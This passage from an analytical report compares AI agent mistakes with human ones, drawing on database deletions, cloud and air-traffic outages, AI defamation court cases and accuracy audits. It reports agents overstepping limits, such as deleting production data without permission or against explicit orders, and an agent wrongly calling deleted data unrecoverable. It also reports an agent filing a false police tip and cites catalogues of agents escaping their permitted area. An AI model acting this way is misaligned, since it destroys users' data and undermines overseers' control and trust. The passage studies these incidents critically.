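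All three incidents looked worse at first than they turned out to be. The Replit agent was wrong to call the data unrecoverable, but people made the same mistake in the other two cases. Grigorev saw no backups on the screen and feared the loss was permanent, and Railway initially indicated to Crane that it could not restore the database.

Later cases may have ended worse. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of a television show in October 2026, weeks before its release, and the show could not air. If the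 report is right, the agent destroyed months of editing, a greater loss than in any of the earlier cases.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing employees, attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon attributed it to user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only that service, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

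The two accounts can be reconciled, since Amazon explained why the interruption was possible and the Financial Times reported what set it off. Granting excessive permissions was a mistake, but the interruption also required a harmful action. Amazon did not describe what the tool did with those permissions, so outsiders can't judge whether an engineer would have done the same. Afterwards the company required a colleague to review access to production systems, which suggests that such a review had not always been mandatory. A human engineer would have benefited from that check as well.

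The dispute over Amazon's shopping website is harder to settle. In March 2026 the site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. Roytburg (2026) sets out the conflicting accounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

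Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than they should have. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

Amazon did not identify the incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI contributed to the six-hour one. The deleted line suggests AI was involved, since people writing for their colleagues have less reason to protect the company's image, but someone may have removed it because it was wrong.

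Even by Amazon's account, an AI tool made a mistake and a person acted on it. Amazon called this user error, which is fair because the engineer could have checked, but the engineer may not have made the error without the tool. Someone who opened the wiki page might have believed it too, or noticed how old it was.

### What a person with the same access could have done

Amazon's defence, that a person could have caused the same interruption by hand, applies to nearly every case here. Railway's system accepted the agent's command as it would have accepted one from an engineer's script. Terraform would also have destroyed the course platform if Grigorev had typed the command himself.

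But this shows only that a person could have made the same mistake. To compare severity, we need to know how likely a person would have been to make it, and a person making the mistake is much easier to imagine in some cases than in others.

The DataTalks.Club case is probably the weakest evidence that AI agents make worse mistakes. Grigorev, who knew the platform better than any agent could, read Claude's proposal and found it sensible. Claude had also given the better advice at the start. It did worse than a careful engineer when it replaced the state file and then deleted everything the file listed. Grigorev had delegated the work and never knew about the replacement, while an engineer who had swapped the files by hand might have remembered it a few minutes later.

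It is harder to picture an employee doing what the PocketOS agent did, which was to hit a login problem, search unrelated files for a password, and delete a storage volume without asking anyone. It is possible, particularly if the employee believed the volume was only a test copy, but most colleagues would find it alarming. The Replit agent also behaved unlike a typical employee, because few people would wipe a database after receiving a written order to change nothing.

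Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from people in three ways. An agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. It is poor at judging how much damage a command could do. When something goes wrong, it tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help.

The drift appears in two of these cases. Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and Claude went from removing a few duplicates to removing everything on a list. The argument about damage is weaker, since Grigorev also failed to see how much the command would destroy. People don't reliably stop to ask for help either. The technician whose work led to the grounding of American flights in November 2026 would be an example.

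Abdelwahab's employer had an interest in the answer, because its own interface had carried out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation. The post admits this. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls such incidents failures of tools, not agents. Madden argues that developers should be able to give an agent access to a database and expect the data to remain intact. Madden's post was partly an advertisement, since it appeared on the blog of Prisma, a company that makes database tools.

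Still, the argument is good when applied to prevention. A narrower token or a 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS from an agent, a tired engineer or a faulty script. But that doesn't mean the three are equally likely to send the command. If agents send it more often, their error rate is higher, even though each error is equally severe.

### Outages that no AI agent caused

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft 365's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). It began with a *latent defect*, a fault that goes unnoticed until certain conditions trigger it.

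Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in a fix for its gateway servers, which pass requests on to email and other services. Under some workloads, the defect caused a bottleneck that used up a server's resources until the server stopped responding. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, while the defect affected newer machines with more processor cores more severely.

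Then several fairly ordinary events coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine automatic switch moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also handles email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. Microsoft said the missing capacity would have been manageable on its own. But when North America reached its busiest hours, servers began to freeze. The system sent their traffic to the healthy servers, which froze too. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports. A separate mechanism meant to keep the failure from spreading also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026).

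Microsoft took about three hours to recognize that the problem was the number of frozen servers and not a surge in traffic. Its usual tools for reversing an update could not quickly undo a change that was months old. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a patch, restart it again and put it back. Some returning servers froze again because of the backlog of requests.

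Users in more than 70 countries reported problems during the outage of Microsoft 365, which about 430 million people use. In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' practices and community services. Some operations did not go ahead, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. However, Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, because the system had queued the mail and delivered it later.

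Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. Outsiders cannot verify who or what wrote the July fix, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells AI coding tools. But no evidence contradicts its account, and the rest of the sequence can be explained without AI.

Microsoft had installed the same faulty code across its gateway, so the servers failed together, like the thousand offices sharing one AI model. Ordinary software was producing highly correlated errors long before companies began using AI agents.

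The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures from every US airport. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the agency's chief, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to Congress on December 1. On October 21, a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician suspended the work and returned on November 13, unaware that a fault in the fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly. After considerable difficulty, the technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

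The router flooded a backup copper line with signals. The FAA reported on its website that there were 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*. The flood made radar and radio communications unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

Departures stopped at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time and resumed at about 8:20 p.m. Aircraft already flying landed safely. Iseminger (2026), citing CBS News, reports in *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause* that airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights that day and at least 3,800 the next. Bedford also said investigators had found no sign of anything related to AI.

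The technician's behaviour only partly fits Abdelwahab's claim that people stop and ask for help. The technician stopped in October, but pushed on in November when faced with the same sort of difficulty, as Hochstein fears AI agents will do when they try to repair outages. One technician can't represent all people, just as one agent can't represent all AI, but pushing on is clearly not unique to machines.

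People also argue about blame when no AI is involved. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that L3Harris attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, and pointed out that it had completed thousands of similar upgrades without disrupting air traffic control. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the router was sound and called the outage "our vendor's error", according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. The administration was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment, which gave it a reason to emphasise how fragile the network was. Like Amazon and Railway, everyone involved had something to gain from a particular diagnosis.

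The closest human counterpart to the agents' deletions is an FAA outage in January 2023, when contract workers deleted critical files from the system that warns pilots of hazards such as closed runways. The FAA halted domestic departures for about an hour and a half. Airlines delayed about 9,700 flights and cancelled another 1,300, according to The Hill's *FAA says ‘damaged database file’ likely to blame for system outage*. The FAA at first suspected a damaged file and later established that people had deleted files.

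People with access to important files do sometimes delete them. This deletion had far wider effects than anything the Replit, DataTalks.Club or PocketOS agents did, only because of what the files were for.

### Hurried patches for flaws that AI had found

Other outages in November 2026 fall between the two groups. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal communications system, and Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and banking outages to botched security patches. AI models had found the flaws that the patches were meant to close. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had given Congress the same explanation.

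AI tools now find security flaws faster than companies can safely repair them, and attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws. Companies therefore rush to install many patches without fully testing each one. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

It is unclear whether any AI system made a mistake here. If the flaws were real, the models worked as intended, and the errors came in choosing, testing or installing the patches. But Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, says an AI tool may find a flaw without predicting what else will break when someone fixes it, and the person who approves the patch sees only the recommendation. Forlini also raises the possibility that the tools overstated how serious some flaws were. If either happened, the AI output contributed to the outages, but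 nobody has published what the tools recommended.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance does not consider the outages a failure. He compares them to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. This is a reasonable way to think about expected harm, because an outage that prevents a serious break-in may be worth the disruption. But it is hard to apply, since nobody can count the break-ins that the patches prevented.

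This explanation applies only to the NSA and the banks. Microsoft's defect also arrived in a fix, but Microsoft traced it to a network capacity upgrade and said that AI was not involved. The FAA's trouble began with the installation of a router.

### Reach, duration and recovery

Enough detail is public to compare all the cases except the two later deletions and the patching outages.

| Case | Who or what set it off | Reach | Duration | Recovery |
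|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | AI agent | Records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Not reported | Data restored |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Disputed | One service in one of 39 regions | "Brief", according to Amazon | Service restored |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | AI agent, with the owner's consent | One course platform | About 24 hours | Data restored |
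| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Disputed; AI advice in at least one incident | Shoppers on the site | Up to 6 hours | Service restored |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | AI agent | Car rental companies and their customers | More than 30 hours | Data restored, apparently in full |
| FAA, January 2023 | Contract workers | 11,000 flights delayed or cancelled | About 1.5 hours | Service restored |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Latent defect | More than 70 countries | 23 hours 50 minutes | No business mail lost |
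| FAA, November 2026 | Technician and network faults | More than 12,800 flights cancelled over two days | Nearly 5 hours | Service restored |

Mistakes by AI agents kept DataTalks.Club and PocketOS offline for about a day each. The defect at Microsoft caused an outage of about the same length, even though Microsoft has far more engineers. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds, but that speed made little difference to how long the repair took.

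The human and AI incidents differ most in reach, mostly because of where people have put AI agents. A mistake at a small company can hurt only that company and its customers, whoever makes it, so Grigorev himself could not have grounded any flights. If the PocketOS agent had held an equally powerful token for an air traffic network, the result would have been very different. The table is therefore weak evidence of how an agent and a person would compare in the same job.

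Small companies may also have the fewest checks on an agent's mistakes. At DataTalks.Club, one person set the permissions, supervised the agent and was responsible for the backups. At Microsoft, load tests, spare capacity and barriers between groups of servers all had to fall short before the outage could spread around the world.

A copy of the data that the mistake could not reach usually limited the losses. Replit had backups, Amazon had a hidden copy of Grigorev's database, Railway kept off-site backups for disasters, and Microsoft's system held undelivered mail in a queue. Neither Grigorev nor Crane knew in advance that such a copy would save their data. Without it, Grigorev expected to lose the records of older courses permanently. Whether the same mistake caused a temporary or permanent loss could therefore depend on a decision the hosting company had made long before.

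Getting the data back does not undo all the harm. The rental companies' customers still lost time waiting at the counter, and cancelled operations still missed their original dates. Judged by harm that could not be undone, the Microsoft outage was by far the most harmful case in the table, even though no business mail disappeared.

News coverage also distorts the comparison. An AI agent that deletes a small company's database can make international news, while a person who does the same usually can't. One reader asked Grigorev whether accidentally wiping a production server by hand had ever led to a blog post too. The famous human errors are therefore mostly enormous, while the famous AI errors include many small ones. Averaging the severity of each set would make human mistakes look far worse, but that conclusion would be as unjustified as its opposite. Some serious AI cases may also stay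 out of the news because companies are reluctant to admit that their AI tools failed.

The reports are least informative about very large failures. No AI agent in these cases caused anything close to the estimated $7 billion in losses from the Microsoft outage. But only about 17 months passed between the Replit deletion and December 2026, and very large failures are rare whatever causes them. The Los Angeles Times counts three nationwide ground stops in the past 25 years, or about 0.12 a year. If AI agents caused disasters of that size at the same rate, there would be about an 84% chance of seeing none in 17 months.

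## False and harmful statements in court cases and audits

AI systems can also do harm with words alone. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person may not find out for months, and by then employers or customers may have read the accusation. The owner of a deleted database, by comparison, finds out quickly and may have a backup. A false accusation of this kind is a *wrongful statement*, meaning a false or harmful statement that injures someone or that the speaker had no right to make.

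Most of the evidence comes from court cases and audits. A judgment can show exactly what an AI system wrote, who complained and how long the error lasted. But people usually sue only over serious accusations, so the false statements that reach court are probably much worse than typical ones. Audits check many answers and can estimate an error rate, but they rarely measure how much harm the errors did.

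### How true facts became a false accusation

On August 28, 2026, a colleague alerted a German doctor to a Google search result about him. The doctor had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June. When someone entered his name and "Freistellung" (release from duties) in AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes its own answers, it produced a detailed account of his departure. According to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, the answer included claims that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual assault and left with a six-figure severance payment.

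None of this had happened to him. The criminal case was real, but it concerned another former university professor.

Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, explains how a system can make this kind of error:

1. It retrieves documents that match the name in the query and details around it, such as a job, an employer or a city.
2. It writes one fluent account from whatever it has retrieved.
3. If two people share enough details, it has no dependable way to tell that the documents describe different people, so it merges them.

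This is the columnist's explanation, and outsiders can't confirm that it applies to AI Mode, but it fits what is known about the case. Both men were former professors, and Xataka reports that the news articles Google linked as sources never mentioned the doctor's name. German crime reports often leave out the name of the accused. If these articles did too, the only name available may have been the one in the search query, and AI Mode may have attached the story to it. Someone reading an ordinary list of links would have had to make that connection themselves.

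A German court reporter had a similar problem with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. The chatbot accused him of committing crimes that he had only written about, apparently because his name appeared in the bylines of the articles. Hardly anyone would mistake the author of a crime report for the criminal, though journalists sometimes confuse two people with similar names or jobs.

The accusation would have been just as damaging to the doctor if a newspaper had printed it. But a journalist would normally confirm the person's identity before reporting that a named professor had been convicted of a sexual offence, and an editor or lawyer might ask for proof. AI Mode published its answer without any such review.

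The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out. Google replied in mid-September that it would take no action, and it kept to that position after a lawyer's letter. Searches with other terms produced similar accounts. On September 24 the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court issued the order without hearing Google first, and Google can still challenge it. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* reports that the court considered the matter urgent because an unlimited number of people could call up the answer, which could seriously damage the doctor's professional standing.

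The judges thought Google could easily have discovered the mistake by confronting its own AI with the doctor's objections (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). Nearly four weeks passed between his complaint and the order. An AI system made the error, but Google prolonged it by refusing to act, so not all of the harm is evidence about AI mistakes. A newspaper that ignored a complaint would also have prolonged the harm from its own error.

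### Whether an AI answer is Google's own statement

The Aachen court relied on an earlier case in Munich. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced AI Overviews. These are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The first began with the claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The summaries described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that had never taken place. One included advice not to pay unjustified demands and to seek legal help.

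The publisher and a subsidiary complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they used its online form. On February 10 a search still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable and banned it from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements mainly because the AI had organised the material in its own words, with headings and advice that the linked pages did not contain, and had associated the publishers with companies that none of the sources connected them to. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

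Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline. Under German law, a newspaper can be held responsible for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

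Few readers check the sources linked in AI summaries. Search Engine Journal cites a Pew Research Center study which found that users clicked a link inside the AI summary in only 1% of the searches that displayed one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those searches, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Readers who don't click may still doubt the answer, but they won't see a source that could correct a false accusation.

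The Munich judges identified a further problem for victims when an AI system creates a false accusation by combining several websites. The victim cannot sue the websites, as they could if one of them had made the accusation, because none of them has said anything wrong. Only the company that runs the system can correct the accusation.

Google told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*). Google announced an appeal but reportedly settled before a higher court ruled. Neither side would say whether the settlement included a payment.

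A Berlin court described the same product very differently four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations, but LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application on June 1. The court reasoned that users recognise the AI answers as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google does not determine what the answers contain, because that depends on what other people have published.

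The two rulings are partly compatible. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and Search Engine Journal notes that the AI had accurately repeated what other sites said. It is reasonable to treat websites as the source of an accurate summary, but not of an accusation that none of them made. But the courts disagree about how much control Google has over its AI, and no higher court has resolved the matter.

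Two cases from September 2025 may limit Google's liability. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint from plastic surgeons because the AI summary they objected to was not false when read as a whole. In Hamburg, an AI Overview had invented harsh customer criticism of a business. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the court ruled that Google must act once someone has shown that a statement is false, but did not hold it liable for every error.

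In the Hamburg, Munich and Aachen cases, the victims had all complained to Google before going to court. The cases therefore don't establish what would happen if a company corrected a false accusation immediately. They are also weak evidence of how often companies do this, because people who get a quick correction have less reason to sue.

### Claims in North America

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT made a serious false accusation that did almost no harm. In 2023 a journalist asked it to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The court considered ChatGPT's warnings that its answers could be wrong, found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent,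 and noted that Walters had suffered no actual loss.

The severity of the statement depended on its reader, who happened to be a journalist with access to the real lawsuit. The result might have been very different if Walters's employer had read it.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, is suing Google for defamation. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. The decision means that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that Google is liable.

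Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and says the chatbot told him so. Adams considered it too early to rule this out because the parties had not yet exchanged evidence. But a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, for the same reason that the Replit agent's apology was. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, but he later dropped that case.

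Neither American ruling awarded damages. Search Engine Journal reports that no American court has directly decided whether Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also covers text that an AI model writes. A case with identifiable business losses might better show how much money a false statement can cost. PPC Land reports that the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025 over fabricated statements about a nonexistent lawsuit by an attorney general. Such a claim could scare off customers.

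*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which was not a defamation case, ended in a small award. Jake Moffatt bought tickets in 2022 after a grandparent's death. The airline's chatbot had wrongly said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of Air Canada's website was accurate and another was not. The Munich court gave a similar answer to Google's argument about links.

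Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. An employee could have caused the same loss by giving Moffatt the wrong policy over the phone. But the chatbot may have misled everyone who asked, and the decision does not record how many other customers received the same advice.

| Case | Court and date | Finding | Outcome |
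|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, February 2024 | Airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice | C$812.02 awarded |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Georgia Superior Court, May 2025 | OpenAI not liable | Claim failed |
| Plastic surgeons v. Google | Frankfurt, September 2025 | Summary not false when read in full | Application rejected |
| Business v. Google | Hamburg, September 2025 | Google must act once someone proves a statement false | Injunction |
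| Two publishers v. Google | Munich, May 2026 | Google directly liable | Injunction; reportedly settled after Google announced an appeal |
| Perfume company v. Google | Berlin, June 2026 | AI answers a new form of search result; no trademark infringement | Application rejected |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Delaware Superior Court, July 2026 | No finding of liability | Case may proceed |
| Doctor v. Google | Aachen, September 2026 | Google responsible for AI Mode's false claims | Injunction; Google can challenge it |

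### Harm without defamation

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, alleging that the chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed children to sexual content. If the allegations are true, the harm could be much worse than a damaged reputation. But a complaint presents only one side, and it is hard to establish how much a chatbot harmed someone who may already have been in distress.

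People can also do this kind of harm. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. The worst outcome of talking to a chatbot is therefore no more severe than the worst outcome of talking to a person. Chatbots may still do more harm in total if they talk to a much larger number of vulnerable people, or are more likely to respond badly. The Kentucky complaint can't show whether either is true.

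An AI agent can also make a false statement to an institution. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on actions its models had taken on real websites. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

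The Philadelphia police objected most to the two months it took to detect and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and the risk grows the longer it goes uncorrected. Here the police were lucky that the spam label seems to have prevented such harm without Anthropic having to notice the error.

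Police also receive false tips from people, some mistaken and some malicious, and Claude's tip was probably no more harmful than most of these. It was unusual because nobody had decided to send it. A person who submits a false tip generally knows they sent it and can withdraw it, but Anthropic could not warn the police about a message it had not noticed.

### How bad human defamation gets

A few cases of human defamation are far more severe than the rest. In 2023 Fox News paid Dominion Voting Systems $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims that Dominion's machines had rigged the 2020 presidential election. The judge had already ruled that the statements were false. In 2022 a Connecticut jury ordered the broadcaster Alex Jones to pay an FBI agent and relatives of Sandy Hook school shooting victims $965 million for claiming that the shooting was a hoax.

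PPC Land puts Starbuck's claim against Google at $15 million, about a fiftieth of the Fox settlement, and the claim may fail. These sums are only a rough guide to severity because they also reflect the defendant's wealth, a jury's wish to punish, and differences between legal systems. The German cases were about stopping the statements and did not put a monetary value on the harm.

The Fox broadcasts reached millions of viewers, while AI Mode's accusation reached only people who searched for the doctor. That group was probably small, but it could easily include patients, colleagues and future employers, whose opinions matter most to him. An AI system can also write about people too obscure for a newspaper to mention, so it may make many small, separate accusations, most of which the victims never discover. These are much harder to count than a few notorious broadcasts.

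The two cases also differ in intent. Private messages disclosed in the Dominion case showed that several Fox hosts and executives doubted the claims, whereas Google had no obvious reason to want people to believe that the doctor was a criminal. Intent affects blame more than harm, since the doctor's reputation suffers either way. However, a person who lies may repeat the lie for years, while a company can correct a mistaken AI answer without abandoning a story it wanted to tell.

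Victims can't easily prove an AI error or confirm that it is gone. A newspaper article has a fixed text, whereas Google's AI generates a new answer for each search. According to the Berlin judgment, these answers are not reliably repeatable. An accusation may disappear on the next search and return when someone words the query slightly differently, as the doctor discovered. Lawyers writing about the Aachen case advise victims to take screenshots that show the search terms, date and time.

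A successful correction can work better for AI than for print. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's summary had changed and told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Anyone who asked the same question would see the new version. A newspaper's correction may never reach the people who read the original article, and Maier (2007), in *Setting the Record Straight*, found that fewer than 2% of newspaper articles with factual errors led to a correction. Neither kind of correction reaches someone who read the false accusation once and never looked again.

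Search Engine Journal expects companies to add checks for questions about named people, or to stop answering when they cannot tell two people apart. Refusing to answer would prevent the worst errors with little loss to searchers, who would still have the ordinary links, but it would also remove many harmless and useful answers.

### How often AI answers are wrong

The largest audit of AI answers about the news did not include a human comparison. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants produced the answers in May and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

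The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, appeared in 31%. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

The 20% figure is more relevant to false statements, because the 45% also includes correct answers with bad references. Even a major inaccuracy may do little harm. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death and the election of his successor. That is a bad mistake for a news service, but it would not hurt many readers, while a wrong drug dose or tax bill could.

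The graders also knew they were assessing AI, and their employers compete with these assistants for an audience. This doesn't mean they were wrong, but blind grading of AI answers mixed with human-written summaries would have been more convincing and would have provided the missing human baseline.

Newspapers provide an approximate baseline for human error. In *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) asked sources for articles in 14 American newspapers to check those articles. The sources reported errors in 61% of local news and feature stories.

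The percentage for newspapers is three times that for the AI assistants, but the two measure different things. Maier counted any error that a source reported, however small, while the broadcasters' 20% includes only major inaccuracies. An article also usually contains more facts than a chatbot's answer, so it has more chances to be wrong. Maier's sources had first-hand knowledge of the events, which would help them notice errors that a journalist grading an AI answer might miss. But some may have objected to accurate reporting they disliked.

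The study is good evidence against assuming that human reporting is nearly free of errors. An AI assistant may also give readers false information by correctly summarising a newspaper article that contains a mistake.

A more recent study, covered by The New York Times in 2026, found errors in about 9% of Google's AI Overviews, according to Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. That is about half the error rate in the EBU and BBC audit, but the difference doesn't show that Google improved, because the two studies tested different products and used different questions.

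Engadget also reports that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. If both figures describe the same sample, about 51% of all answers were correct but unsupported, and about 40% were correct and supported. An unsupported correct answer to a factual question does no immediate harm, but a reader who tries to check it gets little help telling it from a false one. The links are therefore a weaker safeguard than Google suggested in Munich.

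Estimating a daily number of false answers from the 9% would require knowing how many AI Overviews people see each day. Engadget gives figures of 2 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and 16.5 billion Google searches a day, but not every search produces an AI Overview, and a monthly user may see one or several hundred. The share of false answers in ordinary searches could also be higher or lower than 9%, because those searches may be harder or easier than the test questions.

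Even an accurate daily count would include a wrong film release date and a false claim that someone was convicted of sexual assault as one error each. To compare AI answers with newspaper articles, researchers would need to know what share of each makes damaging false claims about real people, how many people read those claims, and how long they take to correct, but the audits measured none of these.

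## Software work in incident catalogues and code records

Individual cases show that AI agents sometimes delete data or break services, but incident catalogues and code records cover far more mistakes. An *incident catalogue* is a collection of reported failures, usually without a count of the uses that went well. Code records contain every change that people and AI agents made to a piece of software, including the harmless ones, so researchers can work out what share went wrong.

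The catalogues contain many severe AI mistakes, but they can't show how common such mistakes are or whether people make fewer. In the code records, AI-written changes go wrong about as often as human ones, and sometimes less often, but those records contain very little information about rare disasters.

### What the catalogues contain

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues cases in which an AI agent took an action that did harm or helped an attacker. The catalogue is part of ROGUE-AI, a system for rebuilding reported incidents and testing what caused them. AI agents searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 199 met the catalogue's criteria. Of those 199, 72 did harm in real use. Researchers had demonstrated another 89 as attacks on commercial products, 28 came from AI companies' own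 tests, and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns.

In 62 of those 72 cases, the agent was doing its job, with no attacker involved, and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that ran on the live database. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases), followed by data leaks and escapes from the area an agent was supposed to stay in (10 each). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and taking a drastic step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm (21). Breaking an explicit rule from the user was the main cause in only seven cases.

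The causes are somewhat uncertain, because language models assigned them. When another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the original labels, its labels matched the originals in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the cause.

News reports of AI failures are often wrong in their details. Wang and colleagues' agents compared each of the 253 incidents with the most detailed source they could open and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. In two more cases, the source contradicted the report. One was the story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, which looked like the most destructive of the deletions by AI agents. This appears to be the case that Tom's Hardware reported in October, and the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

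For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues, which are problem reports that users file on GitHub, a website where programmers store and develop code together. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures of AI coding tools. The failures happened during ordinary work, without any attacker.

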